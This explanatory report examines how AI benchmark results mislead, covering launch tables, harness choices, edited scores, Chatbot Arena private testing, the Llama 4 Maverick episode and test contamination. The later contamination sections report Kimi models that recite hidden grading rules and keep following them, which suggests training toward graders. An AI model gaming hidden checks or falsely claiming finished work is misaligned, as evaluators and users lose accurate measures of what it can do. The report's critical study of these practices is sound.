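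In OpenAI's September table, the six models scored between 92.6 and 96.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond. GPT-6 Astra came first, 2.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, a gap of between four and five questions. Because both models answered the same questions, their separate margins of error overstate the uncertainty about the gap, and it is better to look at the questions that only one of them got right. With a gap this size, the clearest possible result would be five questions that only Astra got right and none that only Claude did. But if two equally good models differed on five questions, one or the other would get all five right one time in 16, which is too often to meet the one-in-20 standard that researchers commonly use.

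Coding tests are often smaller still. OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Its table put Astra at 74.1 per cent on DeepSWE v1.1, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8 and Claude Opus 5 at 73.7. Vellum, a software company that reviewed the launch, notes that the test has 113 tasks and that the two rivals' uncertainty ranges already overlapped on the test's public leaderboard. Astra's score has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and its lead over Gemini amounts to a third of one task. OpenAI's table did not include the 75.4 per cent that Meta had reported for Muse Spark 1.3 earlier that week.

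Scores also vary by chance from run to run, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In its announcement, OpenAI describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result among the reasoning effort levels tested. Picking the best of several noisy results raises the score. If six effort levels were equally good and their results varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the six would average about 1.3 points above the true score. That difference could account for several of Astra's smaller leads, but not its larger ones.

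Some leads are too large for sampling error to explain on any test of reasonable size. On Terminal-Bench Science, for example, Astra scored 64.6 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4 per cent. But launch tables commonly print gaps of half a point and gaps of 40 points in the same way, without margins of error.

### The footnotes to GPT-6 Astra's launch

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games whose rules a model must work out by playing. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 per cent. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". OpenAI says there that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The other two scores came from the standard harness.

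ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, ran Astra with two different harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries.

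| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort under OpenAI's settings than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The run that scored 99.9 per cent under OpenAI's settings cost $18,817, while the run that scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness cost $26,098.

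Many news outlets repeated the contrast between 99.9 and 7.8 per cent, including TNW, which later corrected itself. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a large improvement. The comparison with Anthropic is less secure, since TNW reports that a harness built by the chipmaker Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. In July, OpenAI had reported that its settings raised its older model, Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games, yet the September table gave only Sol's score in the standard harness.

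Other footnotes to the same table show adjustments of many kinds:

- On FrontierCode, Astra received extra instructions about writing clean code that OpenAI adapted from its coding product. OpenAI says it did not optimise them for the test. Even so, Claude Fable 5 stayed slightly ahead, by 64.9 to 64.5 per cent on the extended version.
- On ExploitGym, a security test, OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for its own models. It says this made little difference because they work fast.
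- On BenchCAD, a design test, Claude's scores include three modifications that Anthropic made to the test.
- On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI used the official settings for Claude and set aside the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card.

The last two items show a difficulty in compiling such a table. A score copied from a rival was produced under the rival's settings, but if the compilers test the rival's model themselves, readers may suspect that they didn't try hard to get a good result. A copied score can also be out of date. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 scores from a year earlier, although OpenAI had since released better versions. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results.

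### Two names for one Claude model

For its recent tables, Anthropic also had to choose which version of a model each score should describe. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable, the version on general sale, has safety filters that pass some requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but a benchmark full of technical tasks can trigger the filters more often.

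R&D World (2026) collected the launch figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent and Fable 5 scored 84.3, while GPT-5.5, run in OpenAI's own Codex software, scored 83.4. Anthropic therefore led by 4.6 points with Mythos 5, which was restricted, and by 0.9 with Fable 5, which most customers could buy. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* by the software blogger paddo (2026), Anthropic's September launch table listed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side and explained their 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench in a footnote. This let buyers see how much the safeguards lowered the score, which a single "Claude" column would have hidden.

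Companies don't always make such choices in their own favour. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, Anthropic's table listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6 per cent, higher than the 18.1 per cent in OpenAI's own table. OpenAI listed Claude Fable 5 at 17.4 per cent, slightly higher than Anthropic's figure of 17.1. Vellum notes that Anthropic scored Fable 5 as zero wherever its safeguards were triggered.

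### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI edited the Astra announcement several times after first publishing it on 3 September, Fortune reported (Forlini, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, 2026). Archived copies show some of the changes. OpenAI listed Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test as 4.2 per cent at 2.23 p.m. and 2 per cent by 5.20 p.m., then later changed it back to 4.2, according to a Chinese account of the Fortune story (IT之家, *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化*, 2026). The score listed for Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest tier fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent and then rose to 83.

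The percentages in that row fit a test of 41 problems, so the fall from 87.8% to 78% would mean four fewer problems solved. On a test that small, the margin of error around Claude's original score is about 10 points either way.

OpenAI told Fortune that most results vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were critical. They call it "benchmaxxing" when a company re-runs tests under different conditions until the number improves, and they complained that the system card omitted the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published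 figure.

TNW judged that the edits mostly favoured Astra, though two of Anthropic's health scores went up. A rushed launch explains the pattern at least as well as deliberate gaming does, since a company that had searched for a better hallucination score would have had little reason to give it up. Chen's remedy would help in either case, and OpenAI already does something similar in its system card. In an entry dated 22 September, OpenAI reported that it had revised Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the earlier tests.

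### Bars that did not match their numbers

A chart can mislead even when the figures printed on it are right. During OpenAI's launch broadcast for GPT-5 in August 2025, a chart of SWE-bench Verified showed GPT-5 at 74.9 per cent with reasoning and 52.8 without, beside the older o3 at 69.1 and GPT-4o at 30.8. The 52.8 bar was taller than the 69.1 bar, which was the same height as the 30.8 bar. A second chart, on deceptive behaviour, drew GPT-5's 50.0 per cent as a shorter bar than o3's 47.4. The 50.0 was wrong, and OpenAI's written announcement gave 16.5 per cent.

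Sam Altman called it a "mega chart screwup" and said that the charts in the written announcement were correct. Carelessness is the more likely explanation, because the mismatch was obvious and viewers mocked it within minutes. A chart whose axis starts well above zero attracts less attention. If the axis starts at 90 per cent, the bar for a score of 96.0 is 62 per cent taller than the bar for 93.7, although the scores differ by about 2 per cent.

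### Why developers want their own settings

Testing every model with the same settings can still be unfair to some of them. The strongest evidence is OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which explains why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly at the benchmark's games. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long histories, and its products let them do both. With both features on, Sol's score nearly tripled, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

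A developer knows which features its model was designed to use, and customers will mostly use the model in the developer's products. A test that switches off features customers rely on could underrate the product they are thinking of buying. ARC Prize accepts part of this argument. It now reports results from both harnesses, using one to compare models under a neutral interface and the other to show how well each model does with the features its maker designed for it. Anthropic has presented doing without special software as an achievement. It announced that Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, where earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools.

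The argument supports using a maker's best settings only if every model in the comparison gets them. In the ARC-AGI-3 row that OpenAI published, one model had them and its rivals didn't. The argument also fails when customers can't use the tested version. OpenAI highlighted Astra's 100 per cent on ExploitBench in the opening paragraphs of its announcement, but that score came from a model without production safeguards. The version on sale at launch refuses to write working exploits, which is the task the benchmark measures.

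## How private testing affected the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Developers have less control over Chatbot Arena results than over their own tests, where they choose the settings. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask the questions and pick the winners. But developers still decide which version of a model to enter, and some have tested many versions privately first.

The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

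### From votes to ratings

Visitors to Arena vote between the answers of two unnamed models, or declare a tie. Ranking the models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that takes the strength of each opponent into account. It gives every model *i* a strength πᵢ, and the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

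P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose model A won 75 of its 100 comparisons with B, and B won 60 of its 90 with C. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, because 6/(6+2) is 75 per cent and 2/(2+1) is 67 per cent. They imply that A would beat C in 6/7 of comparisons, or 86 per cent, even though no visitor has compared the two. Arena converts each strength to points by multiplying its base-10 logarithm by 400 and adding a constant. If C has 1,000 points, B has 1,120 and A has 1,311.

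The prediction about A and C is reliable only if visitors keep asking similar questions, a chain of comparisons links every model to every other, and the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs.

A model's Arena rating is an estimate, with a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and about 6 points after 3,000. Errors of that size can change the order of models whose ratings are as close as those of Arena's leaders were in late 2026.

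### Meta's 27 private versions

Arena lets companies enter unreleased models under codenames, see how visitors rate them and then withdraw them. In spring 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues) argued that this practice and several others had distorted the rankings. The paper combined data on about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, which sells language models and had entered several on the leaderboard. The others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. The paper discloses Cohere's involvement and explains that the study began after Cohere staff noticed that one of their models appeared in fewer comparisons than commercial rivals did. Cohere would benefit if Arena took advantages away from larger companies, so the study's reasoning should be checked closely, though most of its figures are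 counts that Arena could correct from its own records.

To find the private models, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the unnamed models which company had made them, and attributed a model to a company if the model consistently named that company. They attributed ten models to Google and 27 to Meta, which tested all 27 in the month before it launched its Llama 4 models. Another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers found no private models from university laboratories.

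Models can be wrong about who made them, so some of these attributions may be mistaken. The three months also included the run-up to a big Meta launch, and other companies may have tested just as heavily at other times. More importantly, the researchers couldn't see the private ratings, so although they showed that Meta had 27 chances to find a flattering score, they couldn't show that it chose a model because of its score.

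Private testing was routine by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public models.

Singh and colleagues called the private testing policy "unstated" and said it favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. It also promised that future rules would say explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the old ones had not. Cohere's staff say they learned of the practice only when they contacted the organisers in late 2024.

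LMArena also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four on the main leaderboard and said they had entered them as an experiment for their study. LMArena's figure includes image models and covers a longer period, so both counts could be right.

### Picking the best of several ratings

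Suppose a company tests several equally good variants and publishes only the highest rating. As with OpenAI's choice of the best result among several reasoning effort levels, part of the winner's lead is luck. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of σ points, the best of *N* ratings will be too high by an average of

σ × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the average value of the largest of *N* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The table assumes a standard error of 10 points, which corresponds to about 1,200 votes per variant.

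| Variants tested | Average error of the best rating | Chance that it is at least 15 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 7% |
| 2 | 6 points | 13% |
| 10 | 15 points | 50% |
| 27 | 20 points | 85% |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

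LMArena objected that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between their scores was statistical noise. That is correct. Two identical models with errors this large would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that can choose between two scores benefits from noise, and the experiment was meant to show how much. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to attribute to chance and probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them.

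The researchers' computer simulation is weaker evidence. They report in one place that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. By the formula above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first figure and about 27 to produce the second. LMArena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how large the gain is in practice. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives about 14 for the same case, so the two sides don't differ much over the effect of luck alone.

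LMArena's main defence was that this error soon disappears, because visitors keep voting after the release and their votes don't depend on the earlier choice. New votes do reduce the error. If a model starts 20 points too high after 1,200 votes and then gets 2,000 new ones, pooling all the votes reduces the error to about 7.5 points. Counting only the new votes would remove it at once. But by then the company has already launched the model with the inflated ranking, and news reports seldom go back to correct it.

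The advantage of picking a variant that voters really prefer lasts after new votes come in. Suppose 27 variants differ in their true appeal with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each rating has an error of 10 points. The highest-rated variant will score about 45 points above the average variant. About 9 of those points are due to luck and will disappear as votes accumulate, but the other 36 will remain.

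LMArena defends private testing. It said that any sizeable gain must come from real improvements to the model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. If a company sells the variant it picked, the final rating accurately measures what visitors think of the product. Developers that enter only one variant lose places to competitors that entered more, but customers aren't misled about which answers people preferred. The defence fails if the company sells a different version, or if customers need different qualities from the ones that win votes.

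### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025 as a model that anyone could download. Meta's launch text, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, advertised an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is the chess rating system that Arena first used.) That version took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The version that Meta had released was different, and it came 32nd when Arena tested it.

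Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version so that people could see what voters had chosen. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this model was customised to appeal to human voters. It added that Meta had not interpreted the rules as Arena expected, and that Arena would change them.

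Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that the one on the leaderboard was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". Meta had therefore disclosed that the version was different, but readers of its announcement had no reason to think the model it released would rank 30 places lower.

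A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", according to Willison's transcript. He said the released version ranked lower because it had not been tuned this way. He took this as evidence that such benchmarks are easy to game, and said Meta would pay more attention to its products.

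His account counts against LMArena's argument that large gains must come from substantial improvements. More votes would not have lowered the experimental Maverick's score, because visitors did like its answers. Their ratings were accurate, but they were for a model that customers couldn't get. The released model did respectably on independent tests but was well short of the top. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models that Epoch was tracking at the time.

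Yann LeCun's remark that Meta used different models for different benchmarks fits what happened on Arena. He also told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Zuckerberg's anger suggests that he had not approved the use of different models beforehand, although LeCun did not say so in that remark. LeCun was senior enough to know, but he did not run the team that built Llama 4, and he gave the interview as he was leaving to found his own company.

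A year after the episode, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI division. Fortune (2026) reminded readers that Meta had manipulated results before, and treated the new scores as provisional until outsiders had checked them.

### Who gets the visitors' questions

Private testing also gives a company data. If a company hosts its own models, requests from Arena visitors pass through its servers, so it can collect every question the models receive. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20 per cent of the comparisons involving their models.

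Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of this data from the number of comparisons its models took part in. OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent and Google 19.2 per cent. Together, 83 open-weight models had received 29.7 per cent, and 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9 per cent. Entering more variants brings in more questions. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent when it went from one variant to three for the experiment.

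LMArena said that the study undercounted open models, which by LMArena's own figures made up 40.9 per cent of the total. The published paper reports the two kinds of open model separately, and together they come to 38.6 per cent, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that some companies' models appear so often because it shows the best models more frequently to give visitors a better experience, and the largest companies tend to have several of the best. In the researchers' sample, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as much as 34 per cent of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3 per cent.

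To test how useful Arena data is for training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their final training data came from Arena: none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent. Each copy then answered the 500 questions in ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's organisers had built from visitors' requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and picked the better one.

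| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 per cent, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the training had taught the model to do well on Arena without making it better in general. But a model could become more helpful in conversation without learning more about academic subjects. Testing its conversations with people who don't use Arena would have been a better way to tell whether the improvement was specific to Arena.

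LMArena objected that ArenaHard differs from Arena because it has fixed questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because models' results on it had a 98.6 per cent correlation with their Arena rankings. That correlation comes from models trained in ordinary ways, and it may weaken for a model trained on this kind of question, as would be predicted by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. The experiment therefore shows that a developer could gain from training on the data, but it does not show how many Arena points the developer would gain, or that Google or OpenAI trained on their data.

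Some of the benefit could come from repeated questions, because a developer with one month's questions has already seen a small part of the next month's test. Cohere received requests through Arena in December 2024, and 7.3 per cent of them were repeated word for word in January.

### Models that stopped appearing

Arena publicly listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found 205 that it had in effect removed without saying so, by reducing how often visitors saw them to nearly zero. Removal affected 80 per cent of closed models, 87.8 per cent of open-weight models and 89 per cent of fully open-source models. The differences are modest, and any leaderboard has to drop old models to make room for new ones.

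The researchers also worried about the effect on the ratings of models that remain. Visitors' questions change over time. Requests in Russian, for example, grew from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. If a model is removed before such a change, its old results still count, but they reflect only the old mix of questions.

In a simulation with four imaginary models, B beat D 90 per cent of the time on one kind of task and only 20 per cent on another. The questions began with mostly the first kind and shifted towards the second. When D was retired halfway through, B's rating still reflected its early wins, and the two were never compared on the later mix of tasks, where D was stronger. Retiring D changed the final order of the four models. Singh and colleagues invented the win rates, and each model has a large effect on the ranking when there are only four,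 so the simulation shows how the error arises but not how much it has distorted Arena's real rankings.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three. They also recommended that it remove open and closed models at equal rates, choose models for comparison more fairly, and list every model it removed.

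LMArena (2025) issued new rules on 27 May. The table compares them with the current ones, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Subject | Rules of May 2025 | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of private variants | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Private scores | Go only to the developer | Go only to the developer |
| Warning label on a new model's score | If more than 10 variants were in testing at once, until 2,000 fresh votes | After any anonymous test, until "enough" fresh votes |
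| Match between the tested and released versions | No written confirmation needed | Written confirmation needed for a model ranked before its release |
| Retired models | Public list from June 2025 | Public list |

Arena therefore adopted the public list but not the two recommendations that would have restricted private testing most. A company can still test 27 variants, see all their scores and withdraw 26 of the variants. The warning label now covers many more models than it did in 2025, when a company could avoid it by testing ten variants at a time. However, the rules no longer set a minimum number of fresh votes.

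The requirement for written confirmation addresses the Maverick problem. It was already in the 30 April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A company can now have a model ranked up to two weeks before its general release, but only if it promises to release the same model to the public. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has been tested again. The April rules also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The current rules no longer mention this option, which may remove another way for companies to show Arena's visitors a special version of a model.

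Arena has also changed how it chooses models for comparison. In 2025 it gave the top ten models three times the usual weight. It now says that each public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments, and that its calculations correct for any differences. That correction protects the ratings but doesn't prevent some companies from collecting more questions than others. Arena also still gives companies conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models.

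### A ranking business with the ranked as customers

The research project became a company in April 2025. That September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on visitors' feedback. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), annualised revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million the following June. Customers pay for what they use, so the figure projects recent sales over a year rather than totalling signed subscriptions. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors put in $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

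Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. The investment research firm Sacra infers from the speed of Arena's growth that a few large customers, mainly leading AI developers and big companies, supplied most of its early revenue. If so, losing one of them would hurt Arena financially. Arena has a conflict of interest similar to that of credit-rating agencies, whose fees are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate.

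Singh and colleagues' data ends before the paid service began, so it can't show whether payments influence the rankings. Arena has published the program that calculates its ratings and some of its data, which would make crude favouritism risky. But paying could raise a company's ranking without any favouritism, because a company that buys more of Arena's feedback should get better at pleasing the site's visitors. In a January 2026 press release, LMArena said that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models for, among other things, "user preferences".

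Arena presents itself as a neutral tester of AI models. When it announced the October investment, it said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It also launched a ranking of how well models are aligned with people's wishes, based on whether they do things the user didn't ask for, misattribute statements, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models came near the top of the first results, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena's independence matters more than it did when it ranked only chat answers, because it now judges its customers on safety as well as popularity.

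Developers still value a high ranking on Arena. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, though it gives no count. Arena's only direct competitor, Yupp, closed in March 2026, which leaves companies few other ways to get a public ranking based on people's votes. Private testing also lets them estimate a model's ranking early. OpenAI, for instance, tested GPT-5 on the site under the codename "summit" before its release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Once a model is public, its developer can no longer stop the test or keep the score off the leaderboard, but it can omit a disappointing rank from its announcement.

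## What happens to a test once companies train towards it

Visitors to Arena write new questions every day, but most benchmarks keep the same questions for years, which gives developers time to train models that do well on them. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975 when he observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. If a school's funding depends on one exam, for example, its teachers will drill pupils for that exam, and marks will probably rise faster than knowledge.

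Some of the work companies do to raise a test score may also improve the skill the test is meant to measure, so Goodhart's law doesn't imply that a model's ability stays the same.

### Memorised answers, similar exercises and real skill

Contamination is often accidental, because companies train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks and their answers are posted. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) distinguish contamination from "benchmaxxing", which they define as training on material that resembles a test, such as invented questions in the same format. Reuel and Hardy used the same word for re-running a test until the score improves. The small Cohere model that improved on ArenaHard after training on Arena data is an example of training on similar material. Branford and Kraft mention a suspicion that developers do this for the coding test SWE-bench.

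Practising on similar exercises can also teach a real skill, so the boundary isn't sharp. New questions help to locate it:

| Reason for a high score | New questions in the same style | Altered tasks that need the same skill |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the test's answers | Score falls | Score falls |
| The model practised on similar material | Score mostly holds | Score falls |
| The model got better at the skill | Score holds | Score holds |

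Qin and colleagues don't expect practice on similar material to help models with newly written questions either. Whether they are right depends on how closely the new questions copy the old format.

The size of a fall also depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model can solve a share *s* of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a random share *m*. Its score on the old test will be

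*m* + (1 − *m*)*s*

Suppose a model can solve a share *s* of a test's questions and has memorised a share *m* of the answers, spread evenly across the questions it can and can't solve. On new questions of equal difficulty, its score will fall by *m*(1 − *s*), to *s*. If it can solve 60 per cent of the questions and has memorised half the answers, its score will fall from 80 per cent to 60. If it can solve 95 per cent and has memorised half, its score will fall only from 97.5 per cent to 95. Memorisation is therefore much harder to detect with a new test when the model is strong.

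### Test questions in the training data

Qin and colleagues searched for memorised test questions in four open-weight base models, which have learned from a large body of text but have not yet been trained to hold conversations. Testers usually show such a model several solved examples and then a new question. The researchers let each model keep writing after its answer and compared the extra text with the rest of the test. They counted a question as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the correct answer.

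| Base model | HumanEval (coding) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | OpenBookQA (science) | Average score on 20 tests | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% leaked | 0.8% leaked | None found | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% leaked | 5.1% leaked | None found | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% leaked | 4.4% leaked | None found | 80.0 | 75.0 |
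| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% leaked | 80.1% leaked | 85.4% leaked | 85.2 | 68.6 |

Baidu's model recited test questions in their original order and in one case copied a spelling mistake ("examble"), which it could hardly have done without training on the test. Matches on the WinoGrande benchmark were misleading because its sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model given one can write the other.

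Marking every leaked question wrong takes ERNIE from first place to last. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved many of those questions anyway. The published figures imply it got 71 of the 73 OpenBookQA questions it didn't recite. On GSM8K it got about 86 per cent of the unrecited questions right, and about 92 per cent of the recited ones. Either the model is good at these old and fairly easy tests, or it had also seen the questions it didn't recite. Its average of 85.2 is unreliable, but the true figure could be well above 68.6.

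Nobody has shown that Baidu put the tests there deliberately. Outsiders can't run the same check on the leading American models, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't release base versions of them.

### Altered tasks and hidden rules

The coding test MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing test, DeepSWE. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 on the changed ones, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0.

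Copied solutions probably don't explain the drop in scores on the altered tasks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch, and their solutions were never added to the public projects they are based on. The models may have been trained on similar tasks. But both models' scores fell by similar amounts and their ranking stayed the same, which would also happen if the altered tasks were just harder.

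The evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro is more direct. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but the hidden grading program checks them. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. It stated at least one rule that appeared to be hidden on 34 of 66 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on six. During ordinary work, K3.1 Pro did so on nine of 63 tasks and Kimi K3 on one.

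An automated judge made these counts, and a model could guess some of the rules, such as vocal ranges, which harmony textbooks list. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, whose experiment Qin and colleagues were repeating, had a better check, which was to edit a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule. The model kept following the old rule, whereas a model that was good at guessing would have followed the new instructions.

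Kimi K3 had already aroused suspicion that it was trained towards benchmarks. LatchBio, a biology software company, reports in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* that the model matched GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos on coding tests but performed more like the older Claude Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's biology tests. The model also kept referring to a "grader", even when there wasn't one. Moonshot may just have concentrated on coding, which would explain the gap in scores but not the references to a grader.

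A lower score on a new edition of a test is weaker evidence that a model was trained towards the old one if the new edition is also harder. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced version 1.1 with tasks whose model solutions change 89 per cent more lines of code on average. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6 to 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3 to 42.8. SWE-2 fell much further, from 50.0 to 23.9. Its developers might have trained it towards the old version, or it might cope badly with large tasks, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

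### The rise of SWE-bench Verified

The creator of SWE-bench Verified rejected it 18 months after launching it. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a real report of a problem and the code from before the problem was fixed, and must change the code so that it passes two sets of hidden tests. One set, which the original code fails, checks that the change fixes the problem, and the other, which the original code passes, checks that the change hasn't broken anything else.

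SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and included some tasks that were impossible as written. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and in August 2024 released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI wanted the test partly for safety work. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the company's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy.

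Companies soon adopted the test for their launches. The percentage of real software problems a model solves is easy to explain to a buyer, and a program can grade the results. But the tasks were small. *SWE-Touch* (2026) puts the average human repair at 13.3 lines of code, almost always in a single file.

Scores rose quickly until August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 74.9 per cent. By February 2026 the record was only 80.9 per cent, a score the blog Clauday attributes to Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown.

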